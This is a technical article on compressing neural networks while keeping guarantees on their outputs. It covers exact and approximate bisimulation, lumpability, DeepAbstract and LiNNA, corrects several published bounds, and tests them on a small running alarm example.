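Two networks must agree on every input if one is derived from the other by steps that cannot change the output. Computer scientists use bisimulation to find such steps for transition systems, which consist of states and labelled moves between them. In a ticket machine, for example, pressing a button moves the machine from one internal state to another. A bisimulation sorts the states into groups so that if one state has a move into some group, every other state in its own group has a move with the same label into that group. The condition covers only single moves, but by induction it extends to sequences of any length, so nobody pressing the buttons can tell two states in the same group apart. Merging each group into a single state therefore gives a smaller system with the same behaviour. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies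 the idea to neural networks, where one step of computation is one layer.

### When neurons can merge

Sort the neurons in each layer of f into groups, keeping every input and every output in a group of its own. For a neuron t and a group S in the layer before it, the pre-sum P(S, t) is the total of the weights on the connections from members of S to t. The grouping is a bisimulation if any two neurons in the same group have

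- the same activation function, for example ReLU,
- the same bias, and
- the same pre-sum from every group of the previous layer.

Two neurons can merge even if their individual incoming weights differ. In Prabhakar's example, one neuron receives weights of 1 and 3 from a group of two neurons, and another receives 2 and 2 from the same group. Both have a pre-sum of 4, so they can merge. Only the total weight matters because the neurons in the earlier group always output the same number as each other.

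The definition places no condition on outgoing weights. None is needed, because a neuron's output depends only on its inputs, and the merged network can add up the outgoing weights of the neurons it combines. Prabhakar finds this surprising, because connections branch both forwards and backwards, and the corresponding notion for random processes puts its condition on the transitions out of a state.

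That network, g, has one neuron for each group, with the group's common activation function and bias. The weight from the neuron for S to the neuron for T is the pre-sum P(S, t), which is the same for every t in T. The proof that g computes the same function as f has three steps.

1. Neurons in the same group of f always have the same output. This is true of the inputs, since each is alone in its group. Suppose it is true in layer k − 1, and write z_S for the common output of group S. A neuron t in layer k, with activation function φ and bias b, then outputs φ(Σ P(S, t)·z_S + b), where the sum runs over the groups S of layer k − 1. Any other neuron in its group has the same φ, the same b and the same pre-sums, and so the same output.
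2. The neurons of g reproduce these outputs. Both networks receive the same inputs. If the neurons of g in layer k − 1 output the values z_S, then the neuron that replaces t computes exactly the expression in step 1.
3. Repeating this for each layer leads to the output layer, where every output is alone in its group. Hence f(x) = g(x).

The proof holds for every x and any activation function. In exact arithmetic, f and g are therefore ε-equivalent with ε = 0 on every domain.

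In the running example, the three hidden neurons all have an incoming weight of 1, and their biases are 0, 0 and −0.9. The first two can merge, although their outgoing weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The result is

g(x) = ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.9),

which equals f(x) for every x and sounds the alarm at the same readings. The third neuron has a different bias and has to stay, even though pruning based on the sample S would have deleted it first.

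The guarantee covers every input, so bisimulation can't take advantage of a limited domain. If the third neuron computed ReLU(x − 2), it would output zero on all of D = [0, 1], but a bisimulation would still keep it. Removing neurons that stay on or stay off throughout D requires a separate bound on each neuron's input over D.

### Finding the coarsest grouping

A network can have many bisimulations, including the trivial one that merges nothing. Prabhakar proves that one of them is coarser than all the others, meaning that each of its groups is a union of groups from any other bisimulation. The algorithm that finds it starts with groups that are too large and splits them:

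1. In each layer, put all neurons with the same activation function and bias into one group.
2. Look for a group T and a group S in the previous layer such that the members of T have different pre-sums from S.
3. Split T so that neurons with the same pre-sum from S stay together, then return to step 2. Stop when no such pair is left.

When the algorithm stops, the grouping meets all three conditions, so it is a bisimulation. It is also the coarsest one. Take any other bisimulation Q. The initial groups don't separate two neurons that Q puts together, since those neurons share an activation function and a bias. Later splits don't separate them either. As long as no split has separated such a pair, S is a union of groups of Q. Two neurons that Q puts together have equal pre-sums from each of those groups, so their pre-sums from S are equal too.

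Let n be the number of neurons in f, m the number of connections, and n̂ the number of neurons in the merged network. One round of searching and splitting takes O(m + n log n) time. Every split adds at least one group, so there are at most n̂ rounds, and the total time is O(n̂(m + n log n)). Checking a proposed grouping takes only O(m) time, because one pass over the connections gives all the pre-sums. This takes much less computation than branch and bound.

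Prabhakar's printed algorithm needs one correction, because it starts with all the inputs in a single group and never splits that group. Suppose f has two inputs and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). Each neuron has a pre-sum of 1 from the group {x₁, x₂}, so the algorithm merges the two neurons, and the result is correct only when x₁ = x₂. Starting with each input in its own group fixes this.

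The coarsest bisimulation gives the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce, but a smaller network may still compute f. For example, the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) are not bisimilar because their incoming weights differ, but one neuron could replace both, since ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x).

### Allowing small differences

Few networks have many neurons that match exactly, so Prabhakar also defines a δ-bisimulation. Neurons in the same group must still share an activation function, but their biases and their pre-sums from each group of the previous layer may each differ by up to δ. The merged network takes its biases and pre-sums from representatives of each group. Different representatives give different networks, and in general none of them computes exactly the same function as f. Xiang and Shao's term "approximate bisimulation" instead refers to the distance between the outputs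 of two networks.

How far can the output move? Let eₖ be a bound on the difference between any neuron in layer k of f and the merged neuron that replaces it. The inputs are unchanged, so e₀ = 0. In each later layer the error has three sources:

- Inherited error. If no layer has more than h neurons and no weight exceeds w in size, errors of up to eₖ₋₁ in the previous layer can add up to h·w·eₖ₋₁.
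- Pre-sums. Each of at most p groups in the previous layer has a pre-sum that is wrong by up to δ. If no neuron's output exceeds V in size, this contributes up to p·V·δ.
- Biases, which contribute up to δ.

ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. (For other activation functions, a constant multiplies the total.) Writing a = h·w and b = (pV + 1)δ gives

eₖ ≤ a·eₖ₋₁ + b.

Prabhakar uses a weaker recursion with 2a in place of a, which unrolls to

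eₖ ≤ b·(1 + 2a + … + (2a)^(k−1)) = b·((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1).

The paper prints (2/a)^k instead of (2a)^k. Chau and colleagues believe this is a typo, and the recursion confirms it. The factor 2 is unnecessary. It comes from assuming that neurons in the same group of f have outputs within eₖ₋₁ of each other, when they may be up to 2eₖ₋₁ apart. Prabhakar states this assumption in the argument for a single layer but never uses it.

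The choice of V is a more serious problem. Prabhakar sets V = Λ‖x‖. Here ‖x‖ is the largest absolute value among the input coordinates, and Λ is a Lipschitz constant, meaning that changing each input by at most r changes the values in any layer by at most Λr. But Λ only limits how much these values can differ from those at x = 0. This choice of V is therefore valid if every hidden layer outputs zero when the input is zero, but it can fail otherwise.

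The theorem as stated is false for networks with biases. In one counterexample, a neuron computes ReLU(x + 50), two neurons in the next layer multiply the result by 1 and by 1.1, and the output adds the two products. At x = 0 the output is 50 + 55 = 105. With δ = 0.1 the two neurons can merge, and if the first is the representative, the output becomes 100. The true error is 5, but the theorem's formula gives about 2.5.

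The repair is easy because V can be any valid limit on the hidden neurons' outputs, for example Λ‖x‖ plus the largest output at x = 0, or a limit from interval arithmetic on D. This also largely answers two criticisms by Chau and colleagues, that the bound concerns one specific input and that it requires the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. A limit V that holds throughout D gives a single error bound for all of D, and interval arithmetic provides such a limit without any Lipschitz constant.

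### A bound of 659 for an error of 9

With δ = 0.9, all three hidden neurons in the running example can now merge, since their incoming weights are equal and their biases differ by at most 0.9. If the first neuron is the representative, the outgoing weights add up to 0.4 + 0.6 + 10 = 11, so g(x) = 11·ReLU(x).

Up to x = 0.9, f(x) is x and g(x) is 11x, so the error is 10x. Above 0.9, both functions rise at the same rate, so the error stays at 9. The maximum error on D is therefore 9, although f never exceeds 2 there. With this g, the alarm sounds from about x = 0.136 instead of 0.955.

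For the formula, the widest layer has h = 3 neurons, the largest weight is w = 10, and each layer has p = 1 group. The steepest slope of f is 11, so Λ = 11, and ‖x‖ is at most 1. No hidden neuron is on at x = 0, so V = 11 is valid here. This gives a = 30 and b = (11 + 1)·0.9 = 10.8. For two layers the bound is

10.8·(1 + 60) = 658.8.

The misprinted version gives about −0.18, which cannot be a bound on an error.

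Most of the gap between 658.8 and 9 comes from applying the network's worst value to every layer and neuron. The table shows the effect of removing these simplifications one at a time.

| Calculation | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|
| Prabhakar's formula, corrected | 658.8 |
| without the unnecessary factor 2 | 334.8 |
| with the actual mismatches in each layer | 27 |
| with the actual outgoing weights | 9.9 |
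| with a separate error for each hidden neuron | 9 |

The third row makes the largest difference. The hidden neurons have identical pre-sums and differ only in their biases, so the error after the first layer is 0.9. The formula gives 10.8 because it allows for a pre-sum error of 0.9 in every layer and multiplies it by values as large as 11. The output neuron hasn't merged with anything, so the second layer adds no new mismatch, and the bound is 30 × 0.9 = 27. The fourth row replaces three outgoing weights of 10 with the real ones, which add up to 11. The last row counts only the third neuron's error, since the others are correct, which leaves 10 × 0.9.

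All of these improvements take little computation, so much of the looseness comes from the formula and not from δ-bisimulation itself. Depth is harder to deal with. For a network with at most 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and a largest weight of 0.5, 2a is 100 and the formula multiplies b by about a million over four layers. To guarantee an output error below 0.05, δ would have to be less than about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is roughly the rounding error of a 32-bit number near 1. Using the actual weights tightens the bound, but it still multiplies the errors from layer to layer as if they never cancelled.

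### Why there is no best approximate grouping

For exact bisimulation, the algorithm finds one grouping that is coarser than all others. For δ > 0, such a grouping may not exist, because being within δ is not transitive. Prabhakar gives an example with three hidden neurons and δ = 0.2. The incoming weights of the first two are 0.8 and 1.0, and the third neuron's weight is within 0.2 of the second but not of the first. The second neuron can merge with either of the others, and both choices give a network of the same size. A grouping coarser than both would have to merge all three, but the weights of the first and third differ by more than 0.2.

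In deeper networks, merging more neurons in one layer can mean merging fewer in the next. Suppose two neurons have pre-sums that differ by δ from one group and by δ, in the same direction, from another. If those two groups merge, the two neurons' pre-sums from the combined group differ by 2δ, which is too much for them to stay in the same group. This cannot happen with exact matching, since differences of zero add up to zero.

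Prabhakar leaves heuristics for finding good groupings to future work and reports no experiments. Chau and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first implementation. It uses a standard clustering method and typically took one or two seconds on digit classifiers with up to eleven hidden layers of 100 neurons. But it compares neurons weight by weight instead of by pre-sums, and for δ > 0 neither test implies the other. Incoming weights of 1 and 3 have the same total as 2 and 2, although each weight differs by 1. Conversely, two weights that each differ by 0.1 can produce pre-sums that differ by 0.2. To apply Prabhakar's formula to the resulting groups, one would therefore have to measure their pre-sum differences instead of reusing the implementation's δ.

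### Merging proportional neurons

*Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2022) derives the same exact condition from lumpability, a method for shrinking Markov chains. Markov chains model systems that jump at random between states. A chain is exactly lumpable if all states in a group receive the same total rate of jumps from each group. Replacing the rates with weights gives Prabhakar's condition on pre-sums.

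Ressi and colleagues extend bisimulation using the fact that ReLU(r·y) = r·ReLU(y) for any r > 0. If the bias and all the incoming weights of one neuron are r times those of another, the first neuron's output is always r times the second's. Their method deletes the first neuron and adds r times its outgoing weights to those of the second. It can now merge ReLU(2x) with ReLU(x). Like bisimulation, the method needs no data and no retraining, and it preserves the output on every input. It also works for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero, but not for functions such as the sigmoid. It doesn't help with the third neuron of the running example, because a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.9 are not a multiple of a weight of 1 and a bias of 0.

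*Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer account with a full proof, but its definition fails when neurons merge in consecutive layers. The definition still compares plain pre-sums, which assumes that all neurons in an earlier group have the same output, but their outputs may be different multiples of one another. Suppose two neurons output x and 2x for positive x, and two neurons in the next layer each copy one of them. Both copies have a pre-sum of 1, so the definition treats them as equal. If f adds the copies, f(x) = 3x, but the merged network gives 2x.

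One way to avoid the error is to work forward from the input and rescale before merging. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by r and multiplying its outgoing weights by r does not change f. Once proportional neurons have been scaled to match, ordinary bisimulation can merge them, and the next layer's weights already include the correct factors.

Their algorithm also has smaller problems. It finds r by dividing one bias by another, which is zero divided by zero for the two copies of ReLU(x) in the running example. A theorem in the 2024 paper gives a running time proportional to the number of connections, but by the paper's own count, the running time grows with the square of the number of neurons in a layer.

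Could a neuron also be replaced by a combination of several others? In general, no. The equation

ReLU(r₁y₁ + r₂y₂) = r₁·ReLU(y₁) + r₂·ReLU(y₂), with r₁ and r₂ positive,

holds only when y₁ and y₂ don't have opposite signs. Take a neuron whose weighted sum is x + (x − 0.9), the total of two sums from the running example. At x = 0.6 it outputs 0.3, but ReLU(0.6) + ReLU(−0.3) is 0.6.

Ressi and colleagues also define a relaxed form, in which biases and pre-sums need to be proportional only up to a small error. They observe that this error spreads through the later layers, but they give no bound on the output. Prabhakar's recursion could supply one, because nearly proportional neurons form a δ-bisimulation after rescaling.

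### What the lumpability experiments measured

The largest reduction in the 2024 paper is in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Ressi and colleagues removed 112 of the 128 neurons in one layer, which cut the network from 205,856 parameters to 116,144, a reduction of 44%, without increasing its error. Each removed neuron had 16 incoming weights, a bias and 784 outgoing weights, which accounts for the whole reduction.

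However, the researchers had created this redundancy themselves. After training the network, they kept the weights of 16 neurons in that layer and overwrote the other 112 with random combinations of them. They then retrained the other layers, but the error stayed slightly above its original level. The phrase "without increasing its error" refers only to the merging step that followed.

The layer also had only positive weights. The previous layer's outputs are never negative, so every neuron is always on unless a negative bias turns it off, and when all neurons are always on, the layer is linear. A linear layer with 16 inputs never needs more than 16 neurons, whatever its weights. The experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how much redundancy remains after training.

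When Ressi and colleagues allowed weights of both signs, merging neurons caused large errors. In the 2022 tests on a classifier of handwritten digits, accuracy fell faster when each removed neuron was a combination of more neurons. With positive weights, the method tolerated some inexactness. The 2024 tests added random deviations of 5%, 10% and 15% of the average weight to the combinations, and the classifier lost less accuracy when each combination involved more neurons. These results are averages over test images, not bounds.

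### How often exact merging applies

Exact merging is of limited use because trained networks hardly ever contain neurons that match. Prabhakar concedes that many networks have no bisimulation that merges many neurons. Chau and colleagues, who allow a neuron to be replaced by a weighted sum of several others, say that exact equality "virtually never holds" in real networks even on a limited set of inputs.

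Training usually starts from random weights, and nothing in ordinary training forces two neurons to become identical. Storing the weights with fewer bits makes matches more likely, but not by enough for wide layers. As a rough estimate, two neurons with 100 incoming four-bit weights each match with a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰ if all patterns are equally likely. Trained weights are less evenly spread, but that can hardly raise the probability enough to matter. Matches are plausible only between neurons with few inputs and very coarse weights. For example, nine incoming weights that can each take two values give 512 patterns, so a layer of 32 such neurons would contain about one matching pair on average, ignoring biases.

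Another option is to create the matches deliberately. *RED* (2021) does this without data. It maps the weights of each layer to a smaller set of values, using peaks in their distribution, and then merges neurons whose weights are identical or close. Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2021) develop this approach in *RED++*, which also works without data, and report that it competes with pruning methods that use data on several families of image networks.

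If only identical neurons merge, compressing f into g takes two steps. Changing the weights turns f into a network f̃ of the same shape, and merging then turns f̃ into g without changing the output. Any difference between the outputs of f and g therefore comes from the first step, so a verifier can compare f with f̃, whose neurons correspond one to one with those of f. *RED* also has a setting that removes a chosen share of non-identical neurons, which adds error in the second step too.

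The objection therefore seems right about exact merging for compressing an ordinary trained network, but exact merging can still be a useful second step after rounding. Approximate redundancy is much more common. In digit classifiers with at least 400 neurons per layer, Chau and colleagues could remove up to 55% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy by merging those with similar weights. For merging on that scale, however, Prabhakar's formula would almost certainly give a bound far too large to use. Chau and colleagues could remove 80% when they compared neurons' outputs on sample data instead of their weights, but the error bound they prove for that method covers only a given set of inputs.

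## Guarantees on a finite set of inputs

Two neurons with quite different weights can output nearly the same numbers on every image in a dataset. Methods that compare outputs can merge such neurons, but bisimulation keeps them separate.

### Describing a neuron by its outputs

Run f on a finite set S of n inputs and record the output of one neuron each time. The n recorded numbers form the neuron's activation vector. Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, merge neurons of the same layer whose vectors lie close together:

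1. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the layer's vectors into a given number of clusters, keeping the squared distances within each cluster small.
2. The neuron nearest the centre of each cluster becomes its representative and keeps its incoming weights.
3. The representative takes over the sum of the cluster's outgoing weights, and the method deletes the other members.

The method goes through the hidden layers from first to last, searching in each for the smallest number of clusters that keeps accuracy above a chosen threshold.

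If all members of each cluster have identical vectors, f and g agree on every input in S, by the bisimulation argument restricted to S. If the vectors differ, errors build up from layer to layer. On each input in S, a neuron's error is at most the error passed to it through its incoming weights plus its distance from its representative. Ashok and colleagues measure that distance over the entire vector, as the square root of the summed squared differences. The resulting bound is valid but loose, because with 10,000 inputs this distance can be 100 times the largest difference on any single input.

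In the running example, S is {0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9}. The first two neurons both have the vector (0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9), and the third has a vector of nine zeros. With two clusters, DeepAbstract merges the first two neurons and keeps the third, as exact bisimulation does. DeepAbstract cannot remove the third neuron without causing an error on S, because no other neuron outputs zero there.

### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

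Chau and colleagues remove this limit by replacing one neuron with a combination of others. The documentation for their software, *LiNNA*, gives an example with three inputs and three neurons, whose vectors are (3, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (5, 2, 3). No two are alike, but the third equals the first plus twice the second. If the neurons feed an output with weights 1, 1 and 0.5, LiNNA can delete the third neuron and change the weights of the other two to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. On the first input, the old network gives 3 + 1 + 2.5 = 6.5 and the new one gives 4.5 + 2 = 6.5.

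In general, LiNNA keeps a subset B of each layer's neurons, called the basis, and approximates the output zᵢ of every other neuron i by

zᵢ(x) ≈ Σ αᵢⱼ zⱼ(x), summed over j in B, for x in S.

The coefficients come from orthogonal projection. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the activation vectors of the basis neurons, and let v be the vector of neuron i. The coefficients

α = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

give the combination with the smallest sum of squared differences from v. (The formula requires that no basis vector is a combination of the others.) LiNNA then deletes neuron i and adds αᵢⱼ times its outgoing weights to those of each basis neuron j. Chau and colleagues also tried linear programming, which minimises the sum of absolute differences. It was no more accurate and took 5,130 seconds on average, against 47 for projection, on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 100 neurons.

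Choosing the basis is hard because finding the best subset of a given size is NP-complete. LiNNA has two approximate methods. The greedy method starts with all neurons and repeatedly removes the neuron, from any layer, that the remaining neurons can best replace. The faster method keeps the neurons whose outputs vary most over S. It takes about one second on the same classifier, and its accuracy is slightly lower than the greedy method's on digits and pictures of clothes but slightly higher on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

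The faster method can keep the wrong neurons. In the running example, the first two neurons vary most, so with a basis of two the method keeps both, although they are identical, and removes the third, which triggers the alarm. This happens even if S also contains x = 1, where the third neuron switches on. With x = 1 in S, the greedy method would instead delete one of the duplicates and lose nothing. Neither method uses the third neuron's outgoing weight of 10.

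In *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks* (2021), Chee, Damle and colleagues had already used the same kind of replacement for image classifiers. They choose the basis with a matrix routine that repeatedly picks the vector least explained by the earlier picks. *STAT* (2024) applies the idea to transformers and removes attention heads as well as neurons.

All these methods can produce perfect results on S for a trivial reason. Each neuron's activation vector has one entry for each of the n inputs in S, so at most n of these vectors can be linearly independent. With ten images, the methods can therefore cut a layer of 1,000 neurons to ten without changing any output on those images, even if the weights are random. Exact agreement on S is evidence of redundancy only if S contains many more inputs than the compressed layer has neurons. Agreement on a small S is therefore less informative,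 although Chau and colleagues count it as an advantage that S can be quite small.

### Two theorems about S

Chau and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers exact replacement. If zᵢ(x) = Σ αᵢⱼ zⱼ(x) for every x in S, then g(x) = f(x) for every x in S. For the proof, let w be the weight from neuron i to some neuron in the next layer, and wⱼ the weight from basis neuron j to that same neuron. After the update, the basis contributes

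Σ (wⱼ + αᵢⱼw)·zⱼ(x) = Σ wⱼzⱼ(x) + w·zᵢ(x),

which is what the basis and neuron i contributed together before. The next layer therefore receives the same sums as in f, and so does every layer after it. The equation holds only where the replacement is exact, so the conclusion is limited to S.

Their Theorem 1 covers approximate replacement in several layers at once. It assumes that

- the activation function never magnifies a difference by more than a factor λ, which is 1 for ReLU,
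- on every x in S, the output of each replaced neuron in f differs from its linear combination by at most τ,
- in each layer, the sum Σ Wᵢ Σ αᵢⱼ has size at most η, where Wᵢ lists the outgoing weights of the replaced neuron i, and
- the input layer stays as it was.

With a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖τ, where ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any weight matrix and L is the number of weight matrices, the theorem states that for every x in S

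‖g(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ b(1 + a + … + a^(L−1)).

The proof follows the error from one layer to the next, as the proof for δ-bisimulation does. An error in one layer reaches the next through the original weights, which accounts for ‖W‖ in a, and through the weights that the replacement added, which accounts for η. The replacements in the layer also add a new error of up to ‖W‖τ.

The printed theorem needs two corrections. First, η adds up coefficients with their signs, so coefficients of 100 and −100 cancel. But a combination with those coefficients shifts by 2 if compressing an earlier layer raises one basis neuron by 0.01 and lowers the other by 0.01. Second, the paper's norm for ‖W‖ normally means the largest sum of absolute outgoing weights from any neuron, but errors add up at the neuron that receives them. If 100 neurons are each off by 0.01 and feed one output with weights of 1, the output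 can be off by 1, although b may be only 0.01. The proof works if η uses absolute values throughout, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights to any neuron, and the error is the largest difference in any coordinate.

In the running example, the basis is the first neuron. The second neuron equals the first, and the third is zero on S, so their coefficients are 1 and 0. The outgoing weight becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 + 10 × 0 = 1, and g(x) = ReLU(x). Every replacement is exact on S, so τ = 0 and both theorems certify an error of zero on S. At x = 1, which is not in S, the error is 1 and the alarm fails.

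Adding x = 1 to S makes the error visible but doesn't remove it. The third neuron's vector becomes nine zeros followed by 0.1, and projection gives it a coefficient of 0.1/3.85, or about 0.026. The new network, g(x) = 1.26x, is wrong by 0.74 at x = 1 and still never triggers the alarm. It is also wrong at inputs where the first g was exact, by 0.23 at x = 0.9, for example. The largest replacement error is τ = 0.074, and the repaired theorem gives a bound of 10.5. Most of the excess over the actual error comes from a term for replacements in the input layer, where none were made. Without that term, the bound is 0.81.

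### What the certificate adds to a test

One can find the largest error on S by running both networks on S and subtracting their outputs. This gives 0.74 in the example, and no theorem about the same inputs can give a smaller valid bound. Theorem 1 does not save computation either, because finding τ requires running f on all of S. Its assumptions and conclusion concern only S, although Chau and colleagues call it an over-approximation guarantee, which suggests a result about unseen inputs. In this respect the theorem is weaker than the bound for δ-bisimulation, which can cover a whole region.

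Unlike a comparison of outputs, the method records which combination of basis neurons replaces each deleted neuron. If g goes wrong on some input, this record can be used to find the neuron responsible and restore it. Chau and colleagues call an input a counterexample if f and g assign it different labels, and they test three ways of choosing a neuron to restore. The simplest picks the neuron that differs most from its replacement on the counterexample. Another also uses the gradient of the network's error. The third, the look-ahead method, tries every deleted neuron and restores the one that helps most. Restoring a neuron means giving back its outgoing weights and subtracting the corresponding amounts from the basis neurons. Its incoming weights also need adjusting if the previous layer has changed.

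At x = 1 in the running example, the third neuron outputs 0.1 in f, but its replacement is zero. The second neuron matches its replacement. The simplest method therefore restores the third neuron, which gives g(x) = ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.9). This equals f everywhere, so one counterexample is enough to repair the network here.

In larger networks, the repair is only certain to fix the counterexample it was made for. Chau and colleagues removed half the neurons from several digit classifiers and collected 1,000 counterexamples for each. The look-ahead method typically restored only one or two neurons per counterexample and took about four seconds. The simplest method took under a second but restored more neurons, and the resulting networks were more accurate on test images. Removing 10% more neurons than necessary and then restoring that many with the simplest method gave better accuracy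 than stopping at the target size. Some of the counterexamples that refinement needs can come from test images, while CEG4N, a method for quantized networks, uses a verifier to search for them.

### How far the networks shrank

Ashok and colleagues compressed MNIST classifiers, allowing accuracy on test images to fall by at most one percentage point.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Neurons removed | Accuracy lost (points) |
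|---|---|---|
| 6 × 50 | 5.7% | 0.10 |
| 6 × 100 | 13.3% | 0.10 |
| 6 × 200 | 30.2% | 0.10 |
| 6 × 300 | 39.9% | 0.20 |
| 6 × 1000 | 61.7% | 0.01 |

Wider networks shrink more because they have more neurons than the task needs. When Ashok and colleagues let accuracy fall to about 95%, the last three hidden layers shrank to around 30 neurons each, whether they started with 50 or 500.

Linear combinations do better than clusters. On an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, Chau and colleagues found LiNNA more accurate than DeepAbstract, and DeepAbstract more accurate than bisimulation, at every level of reduction. LiNNA's accuracy stayed fairly stable until about 60% of the neurons had been removed, both on MNIST and on pictures of clothes, where bisimulation's accuracy fell rapidly from 40%. There was no such stable range on CIFAR-10. DeepAbstract took 3 to 40 minutes on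 MNIST networks of various sizes, while the faster version of LiNNA took two or three seconds.

Part of LiNNA's advantage comes from the data, not the linear combinations. When Chau and colleagues gave LiNNA the neurons' incoming weights instead of their outputs, it did worse than bisimulation at small reductions and better only at large ones.

These comparisons all use accuracy, which can hide disagreement between f and g. Chee and colleagues measured agreement directly. After they halved the computation of VGG16, an image classifier, and retrained it for 60 epochs (passes through the training data), it agreed with the original on 97.3% of CIFAR-10 test images. A network pruned by removing the smallest weights and retrained for 200 epochs had slightly higher accuracy but agreed with the original on only 93.2%, hardly more than a separately trained network (93.0%). The shorter retraining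 may explain some of the gap, but their method combined with a second compression technique reached 95.9% agreement with no retraining, which suggests that the choice of replacement matters too.

### Errors on unseen data

Chau and colleagues also tested the replacements on inputs outside S. They divided each replacement's error on test images by its largest error on S, the training images used to build it. A ratio above one means that the replacement did worse on a new image than on any image in S. When they removed 30% of the neurons from the classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, the geometric mean of the ratios over 100 test images was very small for each neuron. When they removed 90%, the mean stayed below 0.3 in all but one case.

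A geometric mean is a poor guide to large errors, because a single value near zero pulls it down. ReLU neurons often output exactly zero, so such values are common. The maximum is more relevant here, and for some neurons it exceeded one. These maxima are evidence against the claim in Chau and colleagues' introduction that the error on unseen data is "always" closely bounded by the error on S. Theorem 1 does not limit the ratio, which in the running example is 0.1 divided by zero at x = 1.

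Chee and colleagues ran a harsher test by leaving one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes out of S. After they halved the network's computation, it lost only a few points of accuracy on the missing class. Pruning the smallest weights instead eliminated almost all accuracy on that class, and retraining on the other nine did not restore it. Replacements built on nine classes can evidently work on a tenth, at least when all ten consist of similar photographs.

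For a network with one hidden layer, they also prove a bound that applies beyond S. If S is a random sample, the bound limits the average squared difference between f and g over the distribution S was drawn from. But it includes a term that grows with d·m·log(dm), where d is the number of inputs and m the number of hidden neurons. For 784 pixels and 100 neurons, d·m·log(dm) is about 880,000, so S would need millions of images for a useful result unless an unspecified constant is very small. Testing on a fresh random sample gives a far tighter limit.

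### From S to a whole region

A guarantee on every input of D is possible if f − g cannot change too quickly between the points of S. Let Λ be a Lipschitz constant of f − g, and suppose that every x in D has a point s of S within distance r in each coordinate. Then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(s) − g(s)| + Λr.

The largest error on D is therefore at most the largest error on S plus Λr. S need not be a random sample, and this bound doesn't depend on how likely any input is.

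In the running example, f(x) − g(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.9), so Λ = 10. The points 0 and 1 are the furthest from S, at a distance of 0.1. The covering argument therefore gives a bound of 0 + 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the error at x = 1, even though x = 1 was not tested. A finer grid locates the error more precisely. With 100 points at 0.005, 0.015, ..., 0.995, the largest observed error is 0.95 and the bound is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.

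The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. At r = 0.1, one point covers an interval of length 0.2 in each coordinate, so five values are enough for a coordinate scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and therefore needs 5⁵ = 3,125 points. Reducing r to 0.01 raises this to about 312 million, which is still manageable for such small networks. An image of 784 pixels requires 5^784 points at r = 0.1, or about 10^548. No arrangement of the points can reduce this number, because each point covers at most 0.2^784 of the cube's volume.

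For a small box around a single image, one point is enough. If each pixel may change by up to 0.01, the image covers the whole box with r = 0.01, and the remaining difficulty is the size of Λ. Adding a Lipschitz constant of f to one of g gives a valid Λ, but doesn't account for the similarity between the networks. In the running example, this gives 11 + 1 = 12 instead of 10. If g were a copy of f, the true value would be zero, but this method would still give twice the constant of f. A good bound has to track the difference f − g through the layers.

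### When S is the whole domain

If D is finite and small enough, S can contain all of it. An 8-bit sensor has 256 possible readings. Two such sensors give 65,536 combinations and four give about 4.3 billion, which a computer can still run through a small network. Testing every input proves whether f and g agree on D, without a Lipschitz constant or any assumption about the networks' structure. Like any test, it also accounts for the software's rounding errors.

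Even the interval [0, 1] of the running example is finite on a computer, since it contains about 1.07 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers. Testing them all would reveal the missed alarm. Two such inputs would have more than 10^18 combinations, which is too many to test. The number of possible 784-pixel images with 256 grey levels is also finite, but at about 10^1888 it is far too large for exhaustive testing.

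Lookup tables are a less clear case. The ACAS Xu networks were designed to replace a large table of manoeuvre scores. If a system only queries the table's own entries, comparing the original and compressed networks on every entry covers the whole domain. But an aircraft's distance and angles vary continuously, so most readings fall between entries. A guarantee for those readings also requires an argument about what each network does between entries.

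### Bounding the replacement error beyond S

The record of which neuron replaces which can also help on a whole region if the replacement error is bounded there. Ashok and colleagues try this in two ways. Their Theorem 2 considers an input x in S whose coordinates move by given amounts, and multiplies the weight matrices of g together to estimate the effect on the output. This estimate can be too small, because positive and negative weights can cancel in the product even when ReLU stops their effects from cancelling. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the product is 1 − 1 = 0, but moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Taking absolute values of the weights fixes this, but the formula still compares g at the moved input with f at the original one, so it doesn't bound the difference between f and g at the moved input. In the running example, g(1) = 1 is within 0.1 of f(0.9) = 0.9, as the repaired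 formula guarantees, but f(1) is 2.

The paper's Theorem 3 is meant to turn a robustness proof for g into one for f. DeepPoly, a verifier that computes a range for every neuron, runs on g over a small box of inputs. The method then widens each range by the neurons' distance from their representative to get ranges that should hold for f. The proof needs a distance that is valid throughout the box, but the theorem uses one computed on S.

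We can see the consequence by adding a fourth hidden neuron, ReLU(x − 1), with an outgoing weight of 1, to f in the running example. The new neuron is zero on all of D, so f is unchanged there. The third and fourth neurons are both zero on S, so their distance is zero and DeepAbstract can merge them with the fourth as the representative. The theorem then gives an upper bound of 1 for the output of f on the box from 0.8 to 1, although f(1) = 2.

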